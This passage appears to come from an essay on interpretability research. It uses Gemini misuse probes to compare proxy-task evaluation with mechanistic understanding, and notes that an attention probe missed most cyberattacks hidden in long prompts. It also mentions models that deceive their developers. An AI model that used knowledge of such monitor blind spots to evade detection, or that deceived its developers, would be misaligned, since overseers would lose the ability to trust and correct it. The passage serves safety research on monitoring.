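The Gemini probes provide a test of the pragmatic approach. If the developers had used short attacks as their only proxy task, they would have had little reason to prefer either the attention probe or the rolling-window probe, because the two did almost equally well. But the attention probe missed most of the long attacks, while the rolling-window probe missed very few. Performance on short attacks was therefore almost useless for predicting performance on long ones.

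The researchers discovered this failure because they built a second proxy, the set of long prompts. The pragmatic approach therefore let them correct an error that they would not have found by looking only at how interpretable the probe's direction was. However, a new test set can only correct for conditions that somebody has thought to include. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision*, which broadly supports the change of direction, adds that a proxy can drift away from its goal as researchers optimise for it.

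Understanding why a tool works can help predict how it will behave in untested cases. For example, anyone who knows that a probe averages over all tokens can predict, without collecting any examples, that it will miss a short attack in a long prompt. This requires understanding the probe and what changes in the new setting, but not a full explanation of Gemini. The two approaches are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, because a proxy task measures whether a method works under some conditions, and a partial explanation helps predict which other conditions will make it fail.

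Researchers could measure how far such predictions can be trusted by holding out whole types of test, such as another language, much longer prompts or a different kind of deception. They would write down in advance how well each method should do on these tests and why, then count how often their predictions were right. Experts can label the new examples for cyberattacks. Labelling is much harder for a model that deceives its developers without being told to, because the labels would have to come from cases someone had already found by other means.
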